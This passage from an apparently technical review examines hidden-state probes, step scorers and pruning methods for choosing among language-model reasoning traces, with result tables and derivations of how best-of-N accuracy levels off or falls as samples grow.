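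That explanation is plausible, but four models that also differ in size and origin can't establish it. DeepSeek-8B also learned by imitation, and CLUE beat majority vote for it in all three tests. Zhang and colleagues' distilled models learned the same way, and the probe on the 8-billion-parameter Llama version did much better than one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't produce long traces. Imitating long traces therefore seems to make correctness easier to read from the hidden states, even if reinforcement learning has a larger effect.

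### Reading only the text after the deliberation

CLUE skips everything between the two markers. Li and Zhu tested whether that middle part is useful by running HSRM on Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which adds a long deliberation before the written solution. One version of HSRM read the step states from the whole trace, and the other read only those after the deliberation. The results on MATH-500, with eight samples per problem, are:

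| Generator | Mode | States read | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | Within-question AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | No thinking | Solution | 67.1 | 0.631 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Thinking | Whole trace | 82.0 | 0.669 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Thinking | After deliberation | 83.7 | 0.736 |
| Qwen3-4B | No thinking | Solution | 77.6 | 0.657 |
| Qwen3-4B | Thinking | Whole trace | 86.3 | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-4B | Thinking | After deliberation | 87.0 | 0.884 |

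Reading less of the trace gives a better ranking for both models, and for Qwen3-4B the within-question AUROC rises from 0.672 to 0.884. Li and Zhu attribute this to states in mid-deliberation, which reflect whatever the model is considering at that point and may capture a wrong hypothesis that it later abandons. In the multiplication example, a state just after 398 would signal an error even though the trace ends with 408. Zhang and colleagues' results support this explanation, since their probes could judge tentative answers from such states. A signal about the current answer is useful for deciding when to stop reasoning, but it can mislead a verifier that has to judge the final answer.

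A simpler possible explanation is that HSRM averages over the steps, so if a trace has 90 steps of deliberation and 10 of final solution, the solution contributes a tenth of the average. HSRM also takes at most 100 steps, and a long trace may have more. Testing a version that read the whole trace but learned to weight the last steps more heavily would help separate the two explanations.

The better ranking barely changes which answers HSRM returns. Accuracy for Qwen3-4B rises by only 0.7 points, less than the spread between training runs. The thinking-mode figures appear to be averages over three training runs on 100 problems, in which case the gain is two more correct selections out of 300. Within-question AUROC uses only problems with both right and wrong samples, and there are probably few of those when the selected answer is right 87% of the time, so the jump in AUROC may come from a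 small number of problems.

### Could length or unfinished traces explain the gains?

Wrong traces are often longer than right ones, because a model generates more text when it has difficulty with a problem. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) measured how well length alone predicts correctness for three reasoning models with up to 31 billion parameters. Token count had an average AUROC of 0.686 over four benchmarks, slightly better than DeepConf's 0.678. The researchers then sorted the traces into ten groups by length and compared only traces within a group. The AUROC of length fell to 0.524, as expected, while DeepConf's fell only to 0.660. A method that learns a direction in the hidden states from labelled data fell more than DeepConf, from 0.688 to 0.633.

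Hidden states do contain information beyond length. Braun and colleagues also built a score from the hidden state at the marker that ends the deliberation, the same position CLUE uses for its end state. The score measures how closely that state matches directions associated with words for doubt, and it needs no correctness labels. Among traces of similar length, its AUROC averages 0.669. But each AUROC uses one trace per question, so some of that signal may reflect question difficulty. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.81 for hidden-state probes on Qwen3 in thinking mode, only three to four points above a classifier that uses simple features of the text.

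Trace length predicts correctness better for some models than for others. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorts MATH-500 traces into tenths by length. For the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 model, accuracy falls from 91% in the third-shortest tenth to 24% in the longest. The decline is weaker for QwQ-32B, and accuracy is nearly flat for Qwen3. Length is therefore a bigger concern for Zhang and colleagues' distilled models than for HSRM's Qwen3 test. These figures mix easy and hard questions, so they don't show that the longer of two traces for the same question is more likely to be wrong.

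None of the three main experiments controls for length. Zhang and colleagues don't compare their probe with the number of tokens generated so far, and Li and Zhu tested selecting answers by length only with thinking mode off. Liang and colleagues say they tested sensitivity to trace length by using token limits of 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000, but they don't report results for each limit or compare traces of similar length.

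Trace length may affect CLUE especially strongly because CLUE ranks traces by how far their hidden states move. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) finds that raw measures of this movement mix the effects of difficulty and length, and concludes that they need a length correction. CLUE uses only the start and end states, so it may depend less on length than measures that follow the whole path. A vote among the 16 shortest of the 64 traces would be a simple check. If that vote reached 70% for Nemotron on AIME 2024, length alone could explain CLUE's largest gain.

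A trace that reaches the token limit usually has no final answer and counts as wrong, so a verifier can gain accuracy just by detecting unfinished traces. CLUE takes its end state at the closing marker, which these traces never reach, and the paper doesn't explain how CLUE handles them. Avoiding unfinished traces would help CLUE beat a random pick, but probably not majority vote, which already ignores traces without an answer.

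The concern is greater for HSRM's jump to 0.884. An unfinished trace has no text after the deliberation, and that absence alone could indicate that the trace is wrong. The version that reads the whole trace would have no such obvious cue. Li and Zhu report neither the token limit for this test nor the number of unfinished traces, so unfinished traces could account for some of the improvement they attribute to abandoned hypotheses.

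Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem when training their probes by discarding traces longer than 30,000 tokens, which removed about a quarter of the KnowLogic training questions for the smallest model. But they limited traces to 10,000 tokens when testing early stopping, and stopping early can return an answer where the full run would have ended without one. They don't report how often this happened.

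*ROM* (2026) includes the missing controls for a different early-stopping method. The first control keeps the whole trace and adds a prompt for the final answer, so that unfinished traces also produce one. This had little effect on accuracy, so completing unfinished traces can't explain most of ROM's gain. The other controls keep about the same share of the reasoning but choose the stopping point regardless of content. ROM beats cuts at a fixed fraction of the trace by 6.7 to 16.0 points and cuts at random positions by 9.5 to 21.3 points. The stopping point can therefore matter a great deal, but a detector that recognised only easy questions would also pass these controls.

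## Scoring each reasoning step during generation

Early stopping is possible only after the model reaches a tentative answer. A probe that scores every reasoning step can be used earlier, while several solutions to a question are still unfinished, to direct the remaining computation to the most promising ones.

### ReProbe: a score for each step

*ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2026) trains a small Transformer to estimate whether each step of a solution is correct. The prompt makes the generator write one step per line. For every token in a step, the probe reads one of two sets of features. The first is the hidden states of all layers. The second is the attention weights that link the token to the five before it, together with the logits of the most likely next tokens. One Transformer layer combines information across the step's tokens, and the probe averages the result and converts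 it into a probability. The probe has fewer than 10 million parameters, while the larger process reward models in the comparison have 7 to 8 billion.

The training data consists of three solutions to each of 10,800 mathematics problems. A judge model labels the steps after reading the problem, the solution and the correct answer. The judge is either DeepSeek-R1 or the generator itself. Ni and colleagues call the second option self-supervised, since it needs no larger model, but it still requires the correct answers.

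The first test measured how well each method found the wrong steps in solutions by Qwen3-8B. The metric was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect score and roughly the share of wrong steps for a random one. Averaged over eight datasets, the self-supervised probe on hidden states reached 0.604, the best process reward model 0.565 and a random score 0.278. The reward model was slightly ahead on mathematics (0.514 to 0.498), and the probe was clearly ahead on planning and general questions (0.667 to 0.595). A linear probe trained with a label for each token scored 0.124 lower than the corresponding ReProbe. A Transformer trained with token labels lost about half as much, so both the Transformer and the step labels seem to help.

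For best-of-N selection, each solution gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. A solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 gets 0.3 and ranks below one that scores 0.6 on every step, even though the first solution has a higher average.

Beam search uses the scores during generation. It keeps five partial solutions and has the generator write five versions of the next step for each. Of these 25 candidates, it keeps the five whose newest step scores highest, even if all five extend the same partial solution. At the end, it returns the solution with the highest-scoring last step.

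The table gives accuracies in percent for Qwen3-8B. Best-of-N selection used ten solutions per question, or five for planning. The reward model is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. This version of ReProbe reads hidden states and was trained on labels from DeepSeek-R1. The "most probable" column comes from an earlier version of the work, *Reasoning with Confidence* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025), which also scored steps by the probability the generator gave them.

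| Task | Single sample | Most probable, best-of-N | Reward model, best-of-N | ReProbe, best-of-N | Oracle | Reward model, beam | ReProbe, beam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.7 | 92.7 | 99.3 | 88.1 | 86.8 |
| GSM8K | 95.6 | 96.2 | 97.8 | 96.1 | 99.2 | 95.4 | 98.8 |
| ProofNet (proofs) | 74.1 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 74.1 | 97.8 | 93.6 | 95.6 |
| Trip planning | 8.1 | 20.6 | 7.2 | 15.0 | 36.2 | 13.1 | 13.4 |
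| Meeting planning | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 16.0 | – | – |
| Calendar planning | 23.5 | 31.0 | 26.5 | 26.0 | 60.5 | 41.5 | 48.0 |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 86.8 | 84.1 | 88.1 | 88.6 | 98.3 | 79.2 | 96.7 |
| ScienceQA | 92.7 | 96.0 | 96.9 | 96.9 | 99.3 | 83.6 | 96.7 |

In best-of-N selection, the four versions of ReProbe average 61.9% to 62.8%, and the six large reward models, which are 750 to 810 times larger, average 60.0% to 61.5%. But the task doesn't need a trained verifier. Choosing by output probability averages 62.7%, and choosing the solution with the fewest steps averages 61.9%. The 2026 paper leaves both out of this comparison because output-based scores are poor at detecting wrong steps, but they select answers about as well as the probe does. The paper does include output probability in a test of Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode, where it ties with ReProbe at 60.6% over five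 datasets and the best reward model reaches 63.0%.

ReProbe has a clearer lead with beam search, averaging 76.6% over seven datasets, compared with 71.6% for the better of two reward models and 67.6% for a single sample. Some of the gain over a single sample comes from the search itself, since ProofNet accuracy also rises by about 20 points with the reward models. Neither version of the paper reports a beam search guided by output probability, which would show how much the probe contributes. Beam search also writes 25 candidates per step, compared with ten for best-of-10. On MATH, beam search scores below a single sample with every verifier tested.

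Keeping only one partial solution seems to work even worse. In the 2025 version, the generator wrote five candidates for each step at temperature 1.5, and only the best was kept. Accuracy over the eight datasets was at most 49.9%, compared with 59.8% for a single sample at temperature 1. The higher temperature may explain much of the drop.

ReProbe scores 500 MATH solutions in 13 or 14 seconds, while the two fastest 7-billion-parameter reward models take 34 and 37 seconds. The paper's 25-fold speedup is relative to a reward model that takes almost six minutes, partly because of its implementation. ReProbe can also be used to select which steps a reward model should check. On MATH, running the reward model only on steps that ReProbe scored as doubtful avoided 56% of its evaluations and detected wrong steps just as well.

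### Dropping weak traces before they finish

Beam search rewrites every step many times. A simpler approach is to start many traces and abandon the weakest along the way. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind CLUE) does this with a method called STEP. Its scorer is a network with one hidden layer of 512 units that reads the last layer's hidden state at the end of each paragraph. For each generator, it was trained on 5,000 correct and 5,000 wrong traces from older competition problems, with every step given its trace's label. A trace's score is the average of its step scores so far.

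STEP drops a trace only when the graphics processor runs out of memory. A model stores intermediate results for every token it has written, and 64 long traces can fill the memory. The serving software normally pauses some traces until others finish. STEP instead deletes the trace with the lowest score, and the survivors take part in a vote weighted by their scores. With 64 traces per question, the results are:

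| Generator | Test | Majority vote (%) | STEP (%) | Change in tokens | Change in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | 86.7 | 88.3 | −22% | −53% |
| Qwen3-4B | HMMT 2024/25 | 57.9 | 64.2 | −38% | −58% |
| Qwen3-4B | GPQA | 68.1 | 68.5 | −5% | −12% |
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 83.3 | 85.0 | −41% | −61% |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2024/25 | 62.9 | 66.3 | −46% | −63% |
| DeepSeek-8B | GPQA | 67.1 | 68.2 | −13% | −22% |
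| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2025 | 86.7 | 87.5 | −51% | −69% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | HMMT 2024/25 | 65.9 | 67.1 | −58% | −74% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | GPQA | 76.3 | 76.7 | −42% | −59% |

STEP also beats majority vote on a code test and a logic test with all three generators. The savings are smallest when traces are short, because memory then fills later or not at all.

STEP saves time mostly by eliminating waiting. For DeepSeek-8B on HMMT 2025, majority vote spends 1,526 seconds waiting and 1,256 generating, while STEP spends none waiting and 1,024 generating. Any rule that deleted a trace when memory ran out, even at random, would avoid the wait. The main comparisons don't include such a rule, so they can't show how much the probe's choice of traces helps preserve accuracy.

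The accuracy gain comes from the weighted vote. Liang and colleagues also let all 64 traces finish and weighted the vote by the same scores. Across two generators and three tests, this beat majority vote by 1.1 to 6.7 points, and it beat a vote weighted by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B every time. With pruning, the lead over majority vote was 0.4 to 5.0 points. Pruning therefore lowered accuracy by up to 2.5 points, a modest loss for halving the time on long problems. Some of that loss may be noise, since the competition sets are small.

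Bi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning*, prune much harder. Their method, STOP, pauses 64 traces after 2,048 tokens and finishes only the eight with the highest scores. To score a trace, it appends a few special tokens, and a small trained add-on to the generator processes them using the stored results for the trace so far. The training label for each partial trace is the share of its sampled continuations (32, for example) that end correctly. For GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025, the surviving traces are right 75.4% of the time, compared with 71.0% for all 64, and total tokens fall by 72%. Pruning by text similarity or by the generator's confidence saves nearly as many tokens when it also keeps eight traces, while pruning with a separate judge model saves only 54%. The surviving traces are right less often with all three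 methods than with STOP.

A fairer test of early pruning compares it with spending the same number of tokens on fewer complete answers. In the small experiment in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe kept two of six answers after 80 tokens, then picked one of them. Accuracy was 45.6%, better than 95% of random prunings. Finishing three answers and letting the same probe choose gave 40.6%, but the uncertainty range for the five-point difference includes zero, and pruning used more tokens (868 per question versus 814). Bi and colleagues report that, at a fixed budget, pruning raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 84% to nearly 90%.

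### A discarded solution that would have recovered

Suppose two solutions to 17 × 24 develop as follows, with made-up probe scores:

| Step | Solution A | Score | Solution B | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 17 × 20 = 340 | 0.9 | 17 × 25 = 415 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 17 × 4 = 58 | 0.4 | Recheck: 17 × 25 = 425 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 340 + 58 = 398 | 0.4 | 425 − 17 = 408 | 0.9 |

If memory runs out after the first step, STEP keeps A and deletes B. A then gives the wrong answer, 398, and the correct answer is lost. If both had finished, A would have averaged 0.57 and B 0.63, so B would have been selected. ReProbe's weakest-step rule would still have selected A, whose lowest step score is 0.4 compared with B's 0.2, because the rule penalizes a mistake equally whether or not it is later corrected.

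The probe's score for the first step may have been accurate. Suppose that six of eight new continuations from A's first step reach 408, and three of eight from B's. A probe that estimated these chances perfectly would also drop B. Keeping A alone gives a 75% chance of having a correct answer to choose, while keeping both gives 1 − 0.25 × 0.625, or 84%. Pruning is worthwhile only if the tokens it saves are more useful than those nine points, for example because they can be used to generate a new trace.

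### Does the probe find the step that went wrong?

Subhnil and colleagues used this kind of resampling, called rollouts, to label where reasoning fails. They collected 144,000 traces each from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on hard mathematics problems, and divided them into steps of at least 400 tokens. For each wrong trace, they sampled eight or sixteen continuations from about every second step. They counted a partial trace as recoverable if more than 10% of the continuations from that point, or from any later point in the trace, reached the right answer.

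This gives three types of failure. In a capability gap, the trace is unrecoverable from the start. In a PIT, the trace starts out recoverable, but one step makes it unrecoverable. In a near miss, the trace is still recoverable at the last point tested. At 8B, capability gaps make up 53% of the wrong traces, PITs about 38% and near misses about 9%. In the example, A is a PIT whose fatal step is 17 × 4 = 58. B's first step is also wrong, but B recovers from it. ReProbe's labels mark both steps as errors, so detecting wrong steps is a different task from finding the fatal one.

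The fatal step tends to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through the trace for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. Bi and colleagues justify early pruning by arguing that models struggle to recover from a flawed start, but on these problems a check after 2,048 tokens covers at most five steps and would come before the fatal step in many PITs. Traces with capability gaps go wrong from the start, but pruning can't help much there either, because nearly every other attempt at the same problem fails.

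One probe was trained, like STEP's scorer, on final labels copied to every step. At the end of the trace, it scored 81% of the 8B model's PITs and 47% of its near misses at 0.5 or above. High scores are common partly because only 17% of all the traces are wrong. The ranking is a bigger problem for pruning, because among wrong traces the probe tended to score those beyond repair higher. A random PIT outscored a random near miss 76% of the time. With a second probe, trained on rollout results for the wrong traces, this happened only 40% of the time. The two probes also differed in other ways, so the labels may not be the only cause.

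The first probe's score barely changes at the fatal step. For the 8B model, it is 0.035 lower there than at the trace's other steps, but only 0.005 lower than at steps in a similar position. For the 4B model, the difference from steps in a similar position is indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that the probe detects when a trace is going badly but not which step ruined it.

Training a probe to predict the location of the fatal step didn't solve the problem. For the 4B model, the probe's prediction was within two steps of the fatal one in 46.3% of PITs. A rule that always picks the same fraction of the trace's length was that close in 46.9%, and the probe didn't beat it in any of ten runs. Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points under one training setup, so the hidden states probably contain some information about the location.

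Two flaws in the data may hide more of it. An alignment error made the probes read each hidden state somewhat too early, and for about half the traces, the state meant for the final step came from an earlier step. The labels are also noisy because they depend on a small number of rollouts.

A search using rollouts found the step within the same margin in 80.4% of cases, but the labels came from those same rollouts, which inflates the figure. The search tested an average of 6.6 points per trace, with four to eight continuations at each, so locating one mistake required generating roughly 26 to 53 continuations.

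## Probe, majority vote and stated confidence as the number of samples grows

Generating dozens of continuations to locate one mistake takes about as much compute as generating dozens of new answers, which a probe can choose among instead. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* measures how much a probe gains as the number of complete answers grows to 32, and finds that on factual questions the gain stops early in that range.

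### Thirty-two answers to each question

The experiment used two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, and 1,000 questions from each of four datasets: TriviaQA, EntityQuestions, NQ-open (real search queries) and SimpleQA-Verified (on which both models get about 6% right). Each model reasoned before giving a short answer, with a temperature of 0.6.

The probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token before the final answer, after the reasoning has ended. This position was the most stable of the seven the researchers compared, which included the last token of the answer. They trained the probe on roughly one answer to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions and used it unchanged on the other three datasets.

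For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, picking the answer with the highest probe score is right 77.8% of the time with 16 samples, majority vote 76.8% and the oracle 86.0%. Doubling the number of samples to 32 leaves the probe at 77.8% and moves majority vote to 77.1%, while the oracle rises to 87.9%. The gap between the probe and the oracle was only 2.4 points with two samples and is 10.1 points with 32. These are the accuracies in percent for both models, with 32 samples in the last three columns:

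| Generator | Questions | One sample | Majority vote | Probe | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA | 72.9 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | EntityQuestions | 26.7 | 30.6 | 31.5 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | NQ-open | 44.0 | 49.2 | 45.8 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | SimpleQA | 6.6 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 24.6 |
| Ministral-3-8B | TriviaQA | 66.4 | 72.8 | 71.7 | 84.4 |
| Ministral-3-8B | EntityQuestions | 20.7 | 23.7 | 23.1 | 36.3 |
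| Ministral-3-8B | NQ-open | 37.0 | 40.5 | 40.6 | 63.1 |
| Ministral-3-8B | SimpleQA | 6.1 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 26.2 |

The probe scores higher than majority vote in three of the eight rows and lower in five. Seven of the differences are at most 1.1 points, or 11 questions out of 1,000. In the eighth row, Qwen on NQ-open, majority vote leads by 3.4 points. Averaged over all eight rows, the probe scores 3.1 points higher than a single sample and majority vote scores 3.6 points higher. A perfect selector would score about 19.5 points higher.

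The comparison may slightly favour the probe, because the vote groups answers by their normalised wording. Two correct answers with different wordings can therefore split the vote, which doesn't affect the probe. Using a different layer wouldn't have helped the probe much, since its accuracy on TriviaQA stays between 74.8% and 77.8% across all 40 layers of Qwen.

The reason for the weak selection is the one Zhou and colleagues and Bulut warned about. The probe's AUROC is high over all answers and much lower within a question. For Qwen3-14B, the values are:

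| Questions | Probe, all answers | Probe, within question | Answer frequency, within question | Stated confidence, within question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.706 | 0.639 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.683 | 0.601 |
| NQ-open | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.610 | 0.558 |
| SimpleQA | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.512 | 0.576 |

Majority vote uses only answer frequency, the share of samples that give the same answer. Answer frequency ranks the answers to a question about as well as the probe does, so majority vote and the probe perform similarly as selectors. For Ministral, pooled over the four sets, answer frequency scores 0.669, slightly above the probe at 0.637, while stated confidence scores 0.544. Stated confidence is the weakest of the three overall.

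Selection also makes no difference on most questions, because the sampled answers are either all right or all wrong. On TriviaQA, only 266 of the 1,000 questions had both right and wrong answers among ten samples from Qwen. A higher temperature, such as the 1.0 that Orgad and colleagues used for their thirty samples, might produce more questions with mixed answers, where selection can matter. Pairwise training might also improve the ranking.

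### Why accuracy levels off

A simple model of an imperfect probe produces the same flattening. Suppose each sampled answer to a question is correct with probability p. The probe flags a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. The selector returns a random flagged answer, or a random answer if the probe flags none.

A sample is correct and flagged with probability pt, and wrong and flagged with probability (1 − p)f. The chance that the probe flags a given sample is the sum of the two:

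s = pt + (1 − p)f

The share of flagged answers that are correct is pt/s. The probe flags none of N samples with probability (1 − s)ᴺ, and in that case a random answer is correct with probability p(1 − t)/(1 − s). Putting the two cases together gives

accuracy(N) = [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ] × pt/s + (1 − s)ᴺ × p(1 − t)/(1 − s)

As N grows, (1 − s)ᴺ goes to zero and only pt/s remains, so accuracy tends to

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

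With p = 0.3, t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, s is 0.38 and the limit is 0.24/0.38, or 63%. The oracle's accuracy is 1 − 0.7ᴺ.

| N | Probe (%) | Oracle (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 43 | 51 |
| 4 | 55 | 76 |
| 8 | 62 | 94 |
| 16 | 63 | 99.7 |
| Limit | 63 | 100 |

More samples help at first because they make the probe more likely to flag at least one answer. Once that is nearly certain, further samples add right and wrong flagged answers in the same proportion as before, so the chance of picking a right one doesn't change. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the same ceiling for any verifier that accepts or rejects answers. The paper counts a question as failed if the verifier accepts no answers. Under that rule, the curve starts at 24% instead of 30%.

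The limit is easier to understand as odds. A single sample has odds of p/(1 − p) of being correct, and the probe multiplies them by t/f. In the example, odds of 3 to 7 become 12 to 7. Lowering f from 0.2 to 0.1 would double the odds and raise the limit to 77%, whereas raising t from 0.8 to 1.0 would raise it only to 68%. With many samples, a probe can therefore miss some correct answers and still work well, as long as it flags few wrong ones.

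The formula applies to one question at a time. Over a whole test set, the oracle rises much more slowly than 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ suggests, because questions differ in difficulty. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the average MATH problem in 27% of attempts. Ten attempts would solve 96% of the problems if they were all equally hard, but the measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Qwen3-14B shows the same pattern on TriviaQA. If every question had a 72.9% chance of a correct answer, the oracle would reach 93% with two samples, but it reaches only 87.9% with 32.

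The probe's error rates also vary between questions, so average rates predict the limit poorly. Suppose again that p = 0.3 and t = 0.8. A false-flag rate of 0.2 on every question gives a limit of 63%. If the probe instead flags every wrong answer on a fifth of the questions and none on the rest, the average rate is still 0.2, but the limit is 26% on the first group and 100% on the second, or 85% overall. Errors tend to concentrate on particular answers, at least when language models act as judges. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems fooled at least six of eight judge models.

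### Why accuracy can also fall

A probe normally gives each answer a score rather than a flag, and best-of-N selection returns the answer with the highest score. As N grows, the selected answer's score tends to rise, an effect the simple model leaves out. When N is very large, accuracy depends only on how often answers with scores at the very top of the range are correct.

In a made-up example, a model's answers to one question fall into three score bands. Out of every 100 samples, there are:

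| Probe score | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Middle | 24 | 11 | 69% |
| Low | 5 | 55 | 8% |

The few high-scoring wrong answers might share some feature that the probe has learned to associate with correctness, such as a confident tone. To find the accuracy for N samples, let Rᵦ be the share of samples in band b or lower, and cᵦ the share of answers in band b that are correct. The best of the N samples falls in band b with probability Rᵦᴺ − Rᵦ₋₁ᴺ, so

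accuracy(N) = Σ (Rᵦᴺ − Rᵦ₋₁ᴺ) × cᵦ

where the sum runs over the bands and R is zero below the lowest. This is Iyengar's formula for selection by highest score, with ties broken at random. It gives 30% for one sample, 42% for two, 52% for four and 51% for eight. After that, accuracy falls to 41% with 16 samples and 29% with 32, slightly worse than a single sample, and it tends to 20%. The decline happens because a single sample has a 5% chance of landing in the high band, but 32 samples have an 81% chance of including at least one that does.

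The within-question AUROC in this example is 0.79, which is better than the probe achieved on any of the four factual sets. A good AUROC therefore doesn't rule out a decline. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, show exactly which property does. They use the ROC curve, which plots the share of correct answers above a threshold, T, against the share of wrong answers above it, F, as the threshold moves. AUROC is the area under this curve. For one question and N of at least 2, they prove that

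accuracy(N) = 1 − (1 − p) × N × ∫₀¹ [(1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))]ᴺ⁻¹ dF

The part after "1 −" is the chance that a wrong answer scores highest. Any of the N samples could be that answer, and each is wrong with probability 1 − p. If a share F of the wrong answers score above that answer, the expression in square brackets is the chance that another sample scores below it. Raising this to the power N − 1 gives the chance that all the other samples do, and the integral averages over the possible values of F.

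With two samples, the formula reduces to p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUROC, so the within-question AUROC and p are all one needs to know. In the three-band example, that is 0.09 + 0.42 × 0.79, or 42%, as before. With many samples, the area drops out and accuracy tends to

pk / (pk + 1 − p)

where k is the slope of the ROC curve at its starting point, F = 0. This is the earlier limit with k in place of t/f. In the example, the high band holds 3.3% of the correct answers and 5.7% of the wrong ones, so k is 0.58 and the limit is 20%.

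Accuracy can't fall with N if the ROC curve is concave, meaning it never gets steeper as the threshold decreases. The curve is concave when responses with higher scores are always more likely to be correct. The three-band score doesn't meet this condition because responses in the high band are less likely to be correct than those in the middle band.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that accuracy at small N doesn't determine accuracy at large N, because they depend on different parts of the curve. They checked this with language models that rated each answer from 0 to 10. On one GSM8K question, different verifiers gave almost the same accuracy up to three samples and then diverged. Over the full GSM8K test set, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters performed the same at first and diverged later. The proof covers any score, including a probe's, although none of the verifiers tested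 was a probe.

Cobbe and colleagues and Guo and colleagues saw accuracy decline with some text verifiers as the number of samples grew, which seems to be because the verifiers' highest scores were unreliable. The probe in the 32-sample experiment shows no such decline, and the probe in *Inside-Out* still beat majority vote with 1,000 samples.

When the probe's scores can serve as probabilities, a threshold can replace a fixed N. The generator writes answers one at a time and stops at the first that scores above the threshold. Dorner and colleagues prove that, with a concave ROC curve, this is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples, though both methods approach the same accuracy as the number of samples grows. The threshold saves samples on questions where an early answer scores well, but the generator can't produce all the samples in parallel.

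### When the commonest answer is wrong

With enough samples, majority vote returns the generator's most likely answer every time, so its accuracy on any one question goes to either 100% or zero. Which one it reaches depends on the correct answer's share of the samples and how the wrong answers are distributed. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out that an answer with 20% of the samples can win if the other 80% all differ.

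The table compares the two limits for a probe with t = 0.8 and f = 0.2 that picks a random flagged answer:

| Share of samples that are correct | Probe | Vote, one wrong answer | Vote, five equally common wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 73% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 31% | 0% | 0% |

Voting is better whenever the correct answer is the most common one, because even a fairly good probe will sometimes pick a wrong answer. The probe can improve on voting only when the correct answer is less common than a wrong one. Orgad and colleagues' breakdown by type of question shows the same pattern. Which method does better overall depends on the mix of questions in the test, so two methods can nearly tie, as they do on TriviaQA, even if each is much better on some questions.

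*Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of a close vote. Asked who wrote the novel *Intensity*, the model answered "Stephen King" 47 times out of 99 and the correct "Dean Koontz" 42 times. Another vote went to "Steven King", which shows how spelling can split a vote. More samples would probably keep the wrong answer in the lead. Iyengar reports that majority vote among Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to MATH problems levels off near 43% accuracy, although the oracle reaches 98%.

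The most common answer to a difficult question is often wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that majority voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the 198 hardest GPQA questions for one small model and on 65.7% for another. Choosing the best number of samples for each question would have added 14 to 17 points over a single sample, but this requires the answer key, and the study found no usable substitute. Agreement between samples, their entropy, and the probability margin at the answer token all failed to identify the questions on which to avoid voting.

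A probe is worth using only if it is reliable on these questions, and some evidence suggests it is less reliable on them. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* tested Qwen3-14B on multiple-choice questions, presenting each one with its options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer in every order, the probe still scored that answer at about 0.67. In the formula, f is high where the model repeats its mistake, so the probe's advantage shrinks in the cases where majority vote is certain to fail.

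A ranker can also recover a minority answer without using hidden states. Marina and colleagues trained a small one on five features of the text, including an answer's length, its share of the votes and how similar the reasoning behind it is across samples. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, the ranker did better with 18 samples than majority vote did with 99. They didn't compare it with a trained hidden-state probe.

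### Training a model to state the probe's confidence

Because the probe was good at predicting which questions the model would answer correctly but mediocre at telling correct answers from incorrect ones to the same question, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* used it as a source of confidence instead of a selector. The goal was for the model to report the probe's estimate in its own text, so that users wouldn't need access to its hidden states.

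The original model wrote 20 answers to each of 15,000 TriviaQA questions and stated a confidence from 1 to 100 after each answer. The probe scored every answer, and a program replaced the stated confidence and any confidence figure in the reasoning with the probe's score, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. For example, when asked for the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, Qwen answered "York" with a confidence of 85. The probe's score was 0.665, so the program changed the 85 to 66 but kept the wrong answer (the correct one is Glasgow).

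This can produce a contradictory text, such as "definitely true" beside a confidence of 35. Another language model therefore checked whether the wording still matched the number, and the researchers kept one consistent answer per question. They then fine-tuned the base version of the same model on 10,000 of these texts. A second variant used the average probe score over all 20 answers to a question as the label, so every answer to that question had the same target.

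Calibration error in the next table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, with answers sorted into ten groups by confidence. AUROC is computed over all answers. "Other three" is the average over EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA, which the model didn't see in training.

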